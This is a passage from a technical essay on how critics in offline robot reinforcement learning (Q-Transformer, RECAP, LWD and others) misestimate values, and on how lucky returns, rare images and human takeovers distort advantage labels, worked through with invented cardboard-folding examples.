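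QT-Opt, an older robot learning system, did well in the same simulation when the team combined it with CQL, so these results do not show that CQL fails in general. The low score is for one penalty in one architecture, trained on a log made up mostly of noisy copies.

The third test removed the recorded returns from the training target, and performance collapsed again.

### When a lucky return becomes a floor

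Q-Transformer compares the bootstrapped target with the return that the logged episode actually produced, and trains towards the higher of the two:

target ← max[ recorded return, bootstrapped target ]

Using the recorded return in the target speeds up learning. When the only reward comes at the end of an episode, backups propagate it one step at a time, whereas the recorded return includes it from the first step. The recorded return may also counteract the conservative penalty. If the best bin appears in 20% of visits at every backup, the 2% reduction compounds, leaving 58% of the value after 35 backups and only about 1% after 280. On a successful episode, the recorded return restores what the penalty removed from the target.

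The rule comes from *Monte Carlo Augmented Actor-Critic for Sparse Reward Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Wilcox, Dedieu and colleagues (2022), who credit an earlier version for simple offline tasks. They describe the rule as deliberately optimistic near successful demonstrations and say this optimism should diminish as learning proceeds. Their simulated robots could correct values that were too high because they kept practising, which is not possible with a fixed log.

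Chebotar and colleagues argue that the maximum does not change the values on which training settles. The best possible policy must do at least as well as the data policy, so the data policy's return is a lower bound on the optimal value. This is true of the expected return, but a single recorded return is a lower bound only if the same action in the same state always leads to the same result. The same action on cardboard can lead to different results, so the return from one lucky success can be much higher than the optimal value.

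Carrying on with two stuck sheets produces a good box 5% of the time, and the log contains eight such cases. The chance that at least one of them succeeded is about one in three. If exactly one did, a critic that averaged the recorded returns would estimate 1/8, or about 0.13, which is too high but still far below the 0.60 for putting a sheet back.

The maximum makes this much worse. The lucky episode has a target of 1 at every step. The seven failures have a recorded return of 0, but the maximum ignores it whenever the critic's estimate for the next step is higher. If nothing in the images reveals the outcome until the end, the value with k steps left (again without the discount) is

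V(k) = 1/8 × 1 + 7/8 × V(k − 1), with V(0) = 0, so V(k) = 1 − (7/8)ᵏ

| Steps left in the episode | True chance of success | Average of recorded returns | Value under the maximum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| 35 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.99 |

With seven steps left, the estimated value of carrying on already exceeds the true value of putting a sheet back. If one of the two logged recoveries succeeded, the rule would also inflate the value of putting a sheet back, and both estimates would end up close to 1. If both recoveries failed, the rule would not inflate that value, and the robot might well carry on every time.

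This is close to a worst case. Once the camera shows that a box is going wrong, the critic can learn low values for the later images, and the values stop climbing there. But two sheets folded together may look like one for much of the episode. The conservative penalty would hardly help, because carrying on makes up 80% of the logged actions in this state, so it keeps 99.9% of its target.

The Q-Transformer experiments did not vary how random the outcomes were, so they do not show how often this happens on real robots. The collapse in the simulated test rules out simply dropping the recorded returns. A safer floor might be a learned average of the returns from similar states, which would be about 0.13 in this example.

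### What the penalty leaves uncorrected

A logged action can get a wrong value from a lucky return or a misleading image. For example, the half-folded double sheet looked like a single one, so the action of carrying on got a bootstrapped target of 0.85. The conservative penalty barely changes the target in either case, because the action is in the log.

Chebotar and colleagues found related errors when they used the critic to judge whether a task was feasible from the robot's current position. Only 58% of the tasks that the critic classified as feasible actually were. The team then relabelled logged episodes with the instruction for a different, randomly chosen task and set the reward to 0. Training on these extra examples raised that share to 76%, while the share of feasible tasks that the critic identified fell from 93% to 89%.

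The extra examples did not improve the robot's task performance, though. This makes sense if the critic mostly overrated all actions in a state by the same amount, because the best action could still have the highest estimated value.

The fixed target of 0 causes a problem in states where every logged attempt failed. About one log in ten would contain no success among its ten stuck-sheets episodes. The correct targets for carrying on and for putting a sheet back would then both be close to 0, the target for every untried action. Small errors in the network would determine which bin had the highest value, and the robot could make a movement that no robot had tried. CQL pushes up the values of logged actions, so it would at least favour a movement from the log, although the most common one is carrying on.

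Neither penalty applies in states missing from the log. If the gripper picks up three sheets and the log has no such case, Q-Transformer will still output 256 values for each action dimension and choose the highest, without a lower bound on any of them.

### Larger critics since 2023

Q-Transformer showed that a large action-value critic could learn from a fleet's failures, but its success rates are three years old and later work has changed several parts of the method. Springenberg, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Scales to Large Models*, called its network relatively small and its training resource-intensive. They trained models of up to a billion parameters on data from 132 control tasks, including tasks on real robots. Their method has no value penalty and uses a separate policy, which an imitation term keeps near the logged actions.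 They found that this term alone was enough to keep training stable. The critic's targets use the values of actions sampled from that policy instead of the highest value over all actions.

Changing the loss function improved Q-Transformer. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay et al., 2024) trained a 60-million-parameter version to predict a distribution over ranges of values, instead of a single number fitted with squared error. On simulated picking with 500,000 episodes, the best performance rose by 67%. In the paper's Atari experiments, the new loss handled noisy rewards better, but its advantage disappeared when the games were fully deterministic. It therefore seems to help mainly with noise, and would not correct a target that is too high on average, such as one with a floor set by a lucky episode.

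When Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *TQL*, enlarged a standard Transformer critic from 0.4 million to 26 million parameters, average success on one group of simulated tasks fell from 46% to 6%. The larger network relied on only a few of its inputs, and its values jumped sharply between similar actions, which is dangerous for any policy that searches for the highest-valued action. With an added training term that kept the network's attention spread out, larger critics did better than smaller ones.

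Across 25 simulated tasks, Dong and colleagues' method averaged 40%, while Q-Transformer's critic averaged 2%, no better than plain imitation. Dong and colleagues paired that critic with a different policy, so they did not test the 2023 system itself, but the result suggests that the critic's design may not carry over well to other settings.

*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) addresses excessive pessimism by combining a conservative penalty with targets that span several logged steps. The paper reports less pessimistic values and consistently better results than single-step methods on a standard simulated benchmark.

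Some work also applies action-value critics to VLAs, including *RL Token* (2026) and *ALOE* (2026). But Amin and colleagues chose recorded returns for RECAP because they found this approach simple and highly reliable. They acknowledge that it is "less optimal" than an action-value critic that can learn from other policies' data, and leave such critics as a possible extension.

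## Errors in values fitted to recorded outcomes

RECAP's critic learns only from what happened after each logged moment, so it never has to estimate the value of an action that no robot has tried. Q-Transformer needed a conservative penalty to control those estimates. But RECAP's critic must still assign a value to every logged image, including the few that show something unusual. The advantage formula subtracts one of these values from another, so errors in either can carry into the advantage.

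### The critic in full

Amin and colleagues build the critic like the policy, but smaller. Its core is a vision-language model with 670 million parameters, initialised from Google's open model Gemma 3. It receives the robot's current observation and the text instruction, and outputs a probability for each of 201 bins, where each bin stands for a range of possible returns. Training takes the return recorded from that moment to the end of the episode, finds its bin, and minimises the cross-entropy:

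loss = −log p( bin containing R(t) )

The value is the mean of the predicted distribution, where v is the return that each bin stands for:

V = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + p₂₀₁v₂₀₁

Each step has a reward of −1, and a failed episode ends with an additional penalty, C, which Amin and colleagues describe only as large. The default is 300 in RLinf's *RECAP*, an open reimplementation. Because tasks differ in length, Amin and colleagues use each task's maximum episode length to scale the values to between −1 and 0.

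A value therefore mixes time and risk. If failed episodes last about as long as successful ones,

V ≈ −(expected steps remaining) − C × (chance of failure)

With a failure penalty of C = 300, a state with 100 steps to go and a 20% chance of failure is worth −160, the same as a riskless state with 160 steps to go. O'Mahoney and Havoutis (2026) object in *DistAL* that such a critic ranks states by how far along the task they appear, so it gives a grasp that barely holds an object the same value as a secure one. By the formula, the weak grasp should have a lower value because it fails more often. They accept that the failure penalty captures some of this difference, but consider the signal noisy and indirect.

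The bins are wide compared with the differences in value that the advantage depends on. If they are evenly spaced and the longest box-assembly episode runs to the ten-minute limit, neighbouring bins are 150 steps, or three seconds, apart. The advantage compares two moments one second apart, so their targets fall in the same bin two-thirds of the time. The mean of the distribution can still reflect differences smaller than a bin, but only if the network predicts small shifts in probability accurately.

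The team first trains the critic on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. In each later round, the team starts again from this pre-trained critic and fine-tunes it on all the data collected for the task. The team also mixes in a small amount of image and text data from the web to prevent overfitting.

### The case for recorded returns

Fitting values to recorded returns avoids the bias and runaway growth of Q-learning. The returns contain no estimates, so an error at one state cannot enter the training target of an earlier state, and no maximum selects the most overestimated value.

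Amin and colleagues judge from experience that this critic is reliable. Their reported experiments compare ways of training the policy but do not compare the critic with one that estimates action values.

*Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) provides better evidence. The team estimated the values of the policy that collected the data, then used those estimates to improve the policy once while keeping it near the data. Most offline methods go on to estimate the new policy's values from the same data, improve the policy again, and repeat. The team ran three versions with the same kind of policy update on simulated robots. The table gives normalised scores, averaged over ten training runs.

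| Robot and source of data | One step | Several steps | Continual updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, partly trained policy | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Walker, partly trained policy | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Hopper, partly trained policy | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| HalfCheetah, random policy | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| Hopper, random policy | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give two reasons why repetition does harm. As the policy moves away from the data, fewer logged actions resemble its own, and its values become harder to estimate. They call the other problem iterative error exploitation. If the fixed data produce an error ε at each state and action, the critic's estimate for a policy π is

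estimated value of π = true value of π + expected sum of the errors ε that π encounters

The errors act like extra rewards, so each improvement step moves the policy towards actions with larger positive errors. These errors persist because training reuses the same data. In a test of this explanation, separate critics trained on fresh data from the same source did not show the same overestimation, although their squared error also grew as the policy moved away.

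Random data reverse the result because they cover many actions, which keeps the errors small, and because a random policy's own values are poor estimates of what a good policy could achieve. A fleet's log usually records fairly competent behaviour and covers a narrow range of actions. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that one step often works better on such data. When they mixed random data with data from a partly trained policy, a surprisingly small share of the better data was enough for one step to perform better.

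Two differences limit how far this result applies to RECAP. First, the one-step method learned action values by bootstrapping, so the result supports using the data policy's values to improve a policy, but not specifically values fitted to recorded returns. Second, RECAP takes a new improvement step every round. It collects new data before each step and restarts the critic from the pre-trained checkpoint, which Amin and colleagues found useful for avoiding drift. The new data and the restarts should make it harder for old errors to build up, although the old data stay in the training set.

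A single improvement step may also miss some of the available improvement. In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) trained a chain of policies, each held close to the one before. On nine simulated tasks, four-policy chains averaged 69.1 and single policies 66.6 when the total step was small. When it was larger, the chains averaged 79.9 and the single policies 41.9, so much of the benefit was protection against a badly chosen step size. With a critic whose values did not depend on the policy, as in RECAP, longer chains helped on one dataset but collapsed on two expert datasets where a single step still worked well.

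### Rare states and shared images

Wrong values are a problem for states that appear in the logs a few times. RECAP applies the critic only to logged observations, because the deployed policy runs without it, so a state that no log contains, such as three sheets stuck together, never receives a value.

Suppose the two sheets stay stuck for five seconds in ten of 1,000 five-minute episodes. Those frames make up one in 6,000, so the average training loss barely changes if the critic gets all of them wrong. The critic is then likely to assign such a frame about the same value as a common frame that looks similar.

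Sometimes the frames do more than look similar. Two stuck sheets show a double edge of cardboard, and so does a single sheet that the robot has already folded over, which normally happens later in the task. Suppose the camera image is the same in both cases, the folded sheet is worth −28 and the stuck pair is worth −200. (These values are invented, like the others in this example.) If 99 out of 100 such images show a folded sheet, the best possible estimate is

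V = 0.99 × (−28) + 0.01 × (−200) ≈ −30

Longer training would not change this value, because it is the correct average for that image. It is almost right for the folded sheet and 170 steps too high for the stuck pair. The 201 probabilities might contain a small second peak at the bad outcomes, but RECAP uses only their mean. A critic that also received earlier frames could distinguish the two situations.

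O'Mahoney and Havoutis encountered this in practice. In a RECAP-style pipeline, they replaced the constant cost per step with a cost that grew as the camera image became less like the images in the policy's training data. A two-armed robot had to unplug a network cable and pull the lid off a pen. Each success rate comes from 50 attempts.

| Policy | Network cable | Pen lid |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on deployment data | 46% | 42% |
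| RECAP-style reward | 72% | 48% |
| Image-distance reward | 87% | 52% |

Failures with the cable were easy to see, such as an arm missing the port. In failed pen attempts, the robot usually formed a correct grasp that then slipped under load. At individual moments, the image distance separated failed pen attempts from successful ones with a score of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A critic that uses only images cannot lower the value of a grasp whose weakness is not visible in them. The 15-point gain on the cable is borderline evidence with so few attempts, and the authors treat the two rewards as tied on the pen.

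Similar images from different stages of a task cause the same averaging. Yu, Sima and colleagues (2026), who trained robots to fold and hang clothes in *χ0*, say that a critic with no information about the stage gives several different values to what looks like one state. They give their own model a stage label that people add by hand.

A critic can also predict nearly the same value whatever happens in an unfamiliar scene. In real-robot tests in *D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026), two existing models that estimate task progress from video gave similar scores to good and bad action chunks. Neither model had learned from that robot's recorded returns, but if RECAP's critic behaved this way, good and bad actions would receive nearly the same advantage.

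### One outcome per episode

All the training targets in an episode depend on one outcome, so the number of episodes limits how accurately the critic can learn the chance of failure, even if each episode contains many frames.

The failure penalty turns this uncertainty into steps. With a penalty of 300, ten stuck-sheets episodes and a true failure rate of 84%, the average penalty has a standard error of

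300 × √(0.84 × 0.16 / 10) ≈ 35 steps

For the 990 ordinary episodes, which fail 10% of the time, the standard error is only about three steps. A larger penalty increases both numbers in proportion. Differences in episode length add noise.

A large network can also memorise the outcomes of individual episodes. Suppose it does so perfectly, so that V equals the recorded return at every moment. Between t and t + N, the robot collects N rewards of −1, so the return at t is the return at t + N minus N. The estimated advantage is then

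A = −N + R(t+N) − R(t) = 0

If the value network fully memorises the recorded outcomes, every action gets an advantage of zero, including the mistakes. Partial memorisation is harder to spot. If the network recognises a failed episode from the lighting or the print on a piece of cardboard, the value is low from the first frame and does not fall when the mistake happens.

Engineers check for memorisation using episodes held out of training. RLinf recommends a separate set collected by the same policy, and checks whether the critic ranks moments in that set in the same order as their recorded returns. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which describes a humanoid robot for shops, holds out 15% of the data and trains only a small network on top of a frozen image encoder. But measures that prevent memorisation also tend to pull the estimated value of a rare image towards that of the common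 images it resembles. A good average result on held-out episodes would not reveal this error, because rare images are just as scarce there.

### Values of an outdated policy

Even a value function that fit the log perfectly would estimate outcomes under the policies that collected the data, not the policy now on the robots. Amin and colleagues note that in the later rounds the value reflects a weighted combination of the demonstrations and the learned policy. The critic cannot separate them because its input does not identify who was acting. Each box-assembly round added 960 trials, so half of the deployment trials used to train the second round's critic came from the older policy.

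Take the stuck sheets with the simpler reward of 1 for a good box. The data policy put a sheet back 20% of the time, which made the state worth 0.16. Suppose the newest policy puts one back 80% of the time. Its own value is

V = 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.49

Suppose the log also contains a few attempts to shake the pair apart, too few to change the averages noticeably, and 30% of them lead to a good box. Shaking has an advantage of 0.30 − 0.16 = +0.14 relative to the data policy, but 0.30 − 0.49 = −0.19 relative to the newest policy. The critic scores shaking as an improvement, although the robot's newest policy already does better.

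Amin and colleagues cite a proof that, with correct advantages, the new policy performs at least as well as the reference policy. Their reference policy is the data policy, so the proof does not rule out that the new policy performs worse than the one currently on the robots.

An outdated value can also be too low for a state that the robot has since learned to handle, and training then overly discourages actions that lead to that state. Skilled operators can make values too high when they rescue the robot from states that it could not escape alone.

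### How value errors enter the advantage

Although RECAP's critic trains without bootstrapping, the scoring step uses it. Write V̂ for the critic's estimate at an observation o, V for the true value and e for the error, so that V̂ = V + e. Putting this into the formula for the advantage, which compares estimates N steps apart, gives the estimated advantage, Â:

Â = [ r(t) + … + r(t+N−1) + V( o(t+N) ) − V( o(t) ) ] + e( o(t+N) ) − e( o(t) )

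The part in square brackets is the score that a perfect critic would give. The rest is the error:

**advantage error = e( o(t+N) ) − e( o(t) )**

An overestimate at the later observation raises the score of the recorded action, while an overestimate at the starting observation lowers it.

The rewards need the same scaling as the values. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* does this explicitly by dividing the rewards by a scale for the task. If the longest episode has 30,000 steps, scaling changes one second of rewards from −50 to about −0.0017. Without it, every action would get almost the same large negative score.

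Yu and colleagues argue that subtracting two separate predictions amplifies the noise in them. This depends on how much the two errors have in common. If each has a standard deviation of σ and their correlation is ρ, the difference has a standard deviation of

σ × √( 2(1 − ρ) )

If the value estimates at two frames each have an error with standard deviation σ, the error in their difference has a standard deviation of 1.41σ when the two errors are independent and 0.45σ when their correlation is 0.9. Subtraction therefore amplifies errors that vary independently from frame to frame but removes most of an error that persists across frames, such as a bias caused by unusual lighting.

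Yu and colleagues avoid the subtraction by training a model to predict the progress between two images directly. On two clothes-handling tasks, the model's scores were smoother than those of their own RECAP-style baseline, which looked 50 steps ahead, and the resulting policies performed better. The model also used the hand-made stage labels, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from predicting the difference directly. Smooth scores can still be wrong, for example when two stuck sheets look like one folded sheet throughout.

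### A mistake that scores better than the recovery

Return to the stuck pair, with a true value of −200 and an estimate of −30. The state before the lift is worth −100, and the critic estimates that correctly. With N = 50, the score for lifting two sheets is

−50 + (−30) − (−100) = **+20**, when the truth is −50 + (−200) − (−100) = **−150**

Some time later, the robot puts one sheet back and reaches a state worth −120, which the critic also estimates correctly. The score for this recovery is

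−50 + (−120) − (−30) = **−140**, when the truth is −50 + (−120) − (−200) = **+30**

A single overestimate of 170 steps gives the mistake a positive advantage and the recovery a negative one. These values are small for a task that lasts minutes, but subtracting 10,000 from all of them would not change any advantage.

The two errors, +170 and −170, cancel out, so the estimated scores and the true scores both total −120. Checking that the advantages in an episode add up to a sensible total would therefore not reveal the problem.

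If the overestimate stays constant while the sheets are stuck, it cancels out of the advantage of any action whose 50-step window starts and ends in that state. It affects only the advantages of actions whose window crosses into or out of that state. These are the actions in the second before the lift and in the last second before the recovery, about 100 in all.

The robot may instead carry on until the folding jams 20 seconds later, when the image first shows a problem. The critic's overestimate then disappears, and the drop of 170 steps is assigned to the robot's movement in the second before. That movement may have been ordinary, while the lift that caused the jam keeps its score of +20.

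An underestimate has the opposite effect. If the critic gave the stuck pair a value of −300, the lift would score −250 and the recovery +130. Training would discourage the mistake more strongly than it should, which does little harm here. But the same error would also raise the score of every other way out of the state, including bad ones.

### Scoring with the full return

The estimate can also use the whole recorded return, with no later value:

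Â = R(t) − V̂( o(t) ), so that advantage error = −e( o(t) )

RECAP uses both forms. The main text of each version of the paper gives the general formula without specifying N, but the 2025 appendix gives its values. The 50-step lookahead applies only to post-training, when the team improves the policy on one task. During pre-training, Amin and colleagues use the full return by setting N to the length of the episode. The appendix prints that sum as starting from the first step of the episode, presumably by mistake. The full return needs one run of the critic per example instead of two, so they can calculate advantages while the policy trains. They describe it as the noisier estimate but found that it worked well with large amounts of varied data.

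| Recorded action | True advantage | Estimate with N = 50 | Average estimate with the full return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting two stuck sheets | −150 | +20 | −150 |
| Putting one sheet back | +30 | −140 | −140 |

The full return corrects the score for the mistake, because that score no longer includes the critic's estimate for the stuck pair. The score for the recovery stays wrong, because the recovery starts from the overestimated state. The full return also gives more actions a wrong score. If the sheets stay stuck for ten seconds, all 500 actions in that time score 170 steps too low, whereas with N = 50 only the 50 actions just before the recovery do. The error is the same for all 500, so the better actions still score higher on average than the worse ones. But RECAP compares the scores with one threshold for the whole task, so it may mark all responses to the stuck sheets as negative,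 whether good or bad.

The full return also includes random variation from the rest of the episode. If outcomes vary with a standard deviation of 2,000 steps, averaging ten cases leaves a standard error of about 630, far more than the mistake's 150-step effect. Reducing the standard error to 150 would take almost 180 cases. A pre-training dataset may contain that many similar mistakes, but a fleet's log of one task probably won't.

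Some systems use a lookahead between these extremes. RLinf uses ten steps by default, and *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* uses 25. O'Mahoney and Havoutis use the full return throughout. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lengthening the lookahead gradually reduces dependence on the critic's estimates but increases variance.

For the stuck sheets, the error changes more abruptly with N. The lift gets the full error of +170 as long as the later observation falls within the ten seconds when the sheets are stuck, whether N is 10, 50 or 400. The error disappears only when N exceeds 500 and the window reaches past the recovery, but the score for the lift then also includes the effects of everything else the robot did in those ten seconds.

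## What human corrections do to value estimates

An operator who takes over from a struggling robot may soon hand back control or finish the task. These corrections change the recorded outcomes, which raises the critic's values for the states before the takeover. They also give the policy new actions to learn from, all of which RECAP marks as good regardless of its critic's estimates.

### Rescued episodes make dangerous states look promising

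Suppose the robot is holding a box by one corner, and the current policy would succeed from there 30% of the time if left alone. Operators take over in 60% of visits to this state, chosen at random, and then succeed 95% of the time. (These numbers are invented too.) The log shows a success rate of

0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.57 + 0.12 = **0.69**

A critic that fits these outcomes perfectly gives the state a value of 0.69, more than twice what the policy can achieve. Every success label is correct, and more data of the same kind would not correct this overestimate.

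Operators seldom choose at random, though. If they step in only on visits that would otherwise have failed, they rescue 57 of every 100 visits, and the policy still gets its own 30 successes from the visits they leave alone. The log then shows 87% success, although the policy is no better than before. In general,

logged value = policy's own value + share of takeovers × (operators' success rate − policy's success rate on the same visits)

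The better operators are at spotting likely failures, the more their corrections inflate the value estimate. The worst cases may also be harder to rescue. If operators rescued only 80% of them, the logged success rate would be 78%.

The inflated value of the bad grip makes the mistake that led to it look less harmful than it was. If the state before the mistake is worth 0.90, the mistake has a true advantage of 0.30 − 0.90 = −0.60. The estimated advantage is −0.21 with random takeovers and only −0.03 with well-chosen ones.

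*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for critics trained on recorded returns, where a later human recovery can raise the estimated value of the robot's earlier mistakes. *ALOE* makes the related point that values fitted to a mixed log can overrate actions that the current policy cannot carry out reliably. This is the data-policy bias described earlier, in the special case where the operator produced some of the logged data.

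The main text of the RECAP paper by Amin and colleagues gives no separate rule for the returns of episodes with a takeover. If the operator's part counts like any other, RECAP's values have this bias, though the fully autonomous trials reduce it. Box assembly used 600 autonomous trials and 360 with interventions. If the bad grip were equally common in both, the pooled value would be 0.45 with random takeovers and 0.51 with well-chosen ones.

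Human data can also lower values that are too high. In *ROVE*, a humanoid robot wiped handwriting off a board, and a critic trained without human data overrated states in which the robot had erased only part of it. A critic that also learned from human trajectories gave those states lower values. The robot's own attempts rarely included recoveries from such states, so the human data supplied examples that were missing. This evidence comes from plotted value curves, but it shows that the net effect of human data depends on what the log lacked before it was added. In the same study, a critic fitted to recorded returns gave noisy values on an episode with both a failure and a recovery, and those values barely distinguished the two.

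### When operators take over

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, in 24 training runs with about 200,000 steps, and scored the steps with a separately trained critic. Moments when people took over differed from other moments in that progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. The robot's current action was about as good in both cases.

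In practice, takeovers are therefore closer to the well-chosen case than to the random one. They also come late. A bad grip may cause no visible trouble until the robot has pushed at the box for several seconds, so the actions just before a takeover are often not the ones that made it necessary.

### How LWD stores a takeover

In *Learning while Deploying* (LWD), the 16-robot system, Wang and colleagues store human corrections as ordinary transitions, with the operator's actions in place of the policy's and the same reward of 1 for a successful episode and 0 otherwise.

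When training offline on long tasks, LWD computes its bootstrapped targets by adding up the rewards over ten action chunks before using a value estimate. Online, it uses one chunk. Each chunk has 30 actions at 30 commands a second, so the targets cover ten seconds offline and one second online. Wang and colleagues found long targets less effective online, and suggest as one possible reason that they are more likely to cross from the policy's actions to an operator's. They did not test this explanation separately.

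The arithmetic partly supports it. Ten-chunk targets score every robot action in the ten seconds before a takeover using a state that the operator helped to reach. One-chunk targets do this only for actions in the last second, but the inflation can still spread backwards one chunk at a time. LWD sets a state's value to a high quantile of the critic's scores for the actions logged there, including the operator's. The value of the bad grip therefore reflects what a skilled person can do from it. That is a reasonable estimate if the policy soon learns the same rescue, but an overestimate until then.

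### RECAP's fixed positive label

RECAP labels autonomous actions by their estimated advantage but labels every human correction positive. Amin and colleagues say they could have used the critic for corrections too, but chose the fixed label so that the policy would treat corrections as examples of good behaviour. They compare this to DAgger, an older imitation method that trains the policy to copy the actions an expert supplies for states the robot reached by itself.

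Value inflation is another reason to use the fixed label. If a correction returns the robot from the bad grip to a state worth 0.90, its true advantage is +0.60. With the grip overrated at 0.87, the correction's estimated advantage would be only +0.03, which might be too low to pass a threshold. The fixed label protects the correction from this error, but the robot's own actions before the takeover still get their labels from the inflated values.

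The policy also learns to copy the operator's poor actions. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators cannot guarantee the best possible behaviour and that taking over mid-task can be disruptive. They say their labelling of interventions worked well but may not be optimal.

Teegavarapu and colleagues' critic estimated that people's corrective actions were worse than the actions in full human demonstrations and did not consistently move the robot closer to success. Across about 40,000 steps of corrections, the final trained policy's actions generally differed from the human ones and had higher estimated values. The team attributes much of this gap to different strategies, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. An operator who cannot tell which strategy the policy is following may demonstrate another one, and a policy that copies both can mix them.

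### Copying all corrections or selecting among them

*Robo-ValueRL* (Xia, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a robot copies every correction. One task was to insert a chip into a slot with millimetre precision, which the starting policy did successfully 46% of the time. In each round, the team collected 500 attempts, with operators stepping in when needed. One version used DAgger and treated all human corrections as good examples. The others used a critic to pick segments that raised the estimated value. The strict version was designed to favour immediate progress, while the soft version was designed to keep longer and more varied movements.

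| Training after one round | Chip insertion | Block disassembly |
|---|---|---|
| All corrections (DAgger) | 20% | 66% |
| Critic-selected, strict | 56% | 70% |
| Critic-selected, soft | 32% | 84% |

On chip insertion, copying every correction cut the success rate by more than half, while strict selection raised it to 56% after one round and 86% after three. Human operators typically need two or three tries to insert the chip, so their corrections include failed attempts, and labeling every correction as positive would reward those too. On block disassembly, strict selection was only four points better than copying everything, and the soft version did best. The right filter depends on how long a useful movement takes in the task.

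The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. The critic scored all segments of the new attempts, including the robot's own. The selected segments then trained a small add-on network while the original policy stayed frozen, whereas DAgger retrained the policy itself. RECAP also differs from DAgger because it learns from autonomous actions of both kinds, so the 20% can't be used to predict how RECAP would do.

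*ALOE* includes a comparison closer to RECAP, on a task of packing phone accessories into a box. Its version of RECAP labelled all corrections and the top 10% of autonomous actions positive, and succeeded in 70% of 60 trials. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which used the same kind of critic but weighted every action by its estimated advantage, reached 80%. Plain DAgger reached 55%. The ten-point gap between RECAP and AWR could be due to chance, and the two also train the policy differently. Corrections made up 81% of the frames early in this task and 6% by the end, so a fixed label has the most influence in the first rounds.

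Training a policy to copy human examples can limit its performance even when the examples are useful. On a task of routing two cable branches, Luo and colleagues added a constant penalty for departing from a reference action learned from human data. In a single run of each, the policy with the penalty succeeded 45% of the time after about 70 minutes of training, compared with 90% for the policy without it.

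### What corrections contribute

Amin and colleagues argue that corrections can fix large mistakes and find actions that the policy would not try by itself. A policy that always keeps folding when two sheets are stuck together will never produce an example of putting one back, however accurate its critic is, but an operator can supply that example in the first round.

Corrections were not always necessary in these experiments. On T-shirt folding, two rounds of purely autonomous data raised the number of successes per hour by 50%. In another test, autonomous data alone removed a specific folding error, and the policy then succeeded 97% of the time. Whether corrections or autonomous data helped more depended on the task, and using both generally gave the best results.

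Teegavarapu and colleagues provide more direct evidence on exploration. Their method adds a reward bonus to the operator's actions, and they compared it with a method that combines imitation of corrections with reinforcement learning but gives no bonus. With a two-armed robot, the bonus raised success at putting a bottle into a backpack's side pocket from 0% to 50%, and success at pouring coffee beans from a test tube from 30% to 70%, although the second result comes from only ten trials per method. The bonus also reduced interventions. Giving corrections extra weight can therefore help, even though they are imperfect.

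With a single critic, the bonus would create another version of the rescue problem. Bootstrapping would carry the bonus back to the robot's actions that triggered the takeover, and the policy would learn to cause takeovers. The method therefore uses two critics. One learns only the task reward and supplies the value of the next state. The other adds the bonus and guides the policy, so the bonus raises the value of the corrections but not of the actions that led to them. In simulation, success remained stable with two critics as the bonus grew fiftyfold, but fell with one.

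### Three ways to treat a takeover

The simplest remedy is to end the return at the takeover, so that the operator's success no longer counts for the robot's earlier actions. Training then needs a rule for what the interrupted attempt was worth. In the bad-grip example, where the true value is 0.30, the obvious rules give these results:

| Rule for rescued visits | Value with random takeovers | Value if operators take over only on visits that would fail |
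|---|---|---|
| Keep the recorded outcome | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Leave them out | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Count them as failures | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Leaving out rescued visits works only if takeovers are random. Counting them as failures assumes that operators never step in unnecessarily, which is probably closer to the truth because people tend to step in when progress has stalled. Even so, a cautious operator would make the critic too pessimistic. *ALOE* counts takeovers as failures and still stores the operator's recovery for training, but its experiments do not separately test the effect of counting takeovers as failures.

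Another existing method, RLIF, penalises the robot for needing help by giving a negative reward to the states before a takeover. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested it with four people correcting simulated robots on two tasks, and it failed to learn within the allotted time. A method that stored the corrections as ordinary data also failed, so the penalty may not have been the cause.

Luo and colleagues use a milder version, which trains the critic to rank up to ten robot actions before each takeover below a reference action learned from successful human data. Those ten actions cover one second, so the ranking does not correct earlier mistakes. Operators can also mark a state as unrecoverable, which gives it the value of a failure. Removing the whole value-shaping module reduced success at cable routing from 95.0% to 46.7%. But the module also keeps the critic from undervaluing the reference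 actions, so the drop cannot be attributed to the loss of the ranking alone.

The remaining option is to estimate the value of the current policy alone. *ALOE* does this by bootstrapping from an action that the current policy would choose in the next state:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ × average of Q(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from the current policy

At a takeover, the target then depends on what the policy would have done next instead of what the operator did. This directly addresses the inflation but brings back extrapolation error, because the operator took over before the policy could carry out that action.

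*ALOE* compared bootstrapped targets with recorded returns on laundry folding, using critics that ignored the action. Success was 50.3% with bootstrapped targets and 45.0% with recorded returns, a difference smaller than the standard error of either figure. However, the full *ALOE* critic's estimates correlated more strongly with the current policy's actual returns (0.96) than those of a critic fitted to recorded returns (0.76).

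None of these experiments changes only the rule at takeover, and no rule can show what would have happened if the operator had not stepped in. Where a failure wastes only some cardboard, operators can let some robots continue without help and measure the 30% directly. RECAP already collects such trials in every round, but it trains its critic on them together with the rescued ones.

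## How a wrong advantage label changes the policy

RECAP converts each advantage estimate into one of two labels, and the policy learns only from the label, so even a large error in the estimate is harmless if the estimate stays on the correct side of the threshold. Near the threshold, a small error can cause a bad action to be labeled as good, and the policy then learns to imitate it.

### From a score to a label

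Amin and colleagues carry out this step, called policy extraction, as follows:

1. The critic scores every logged action by its advantage.
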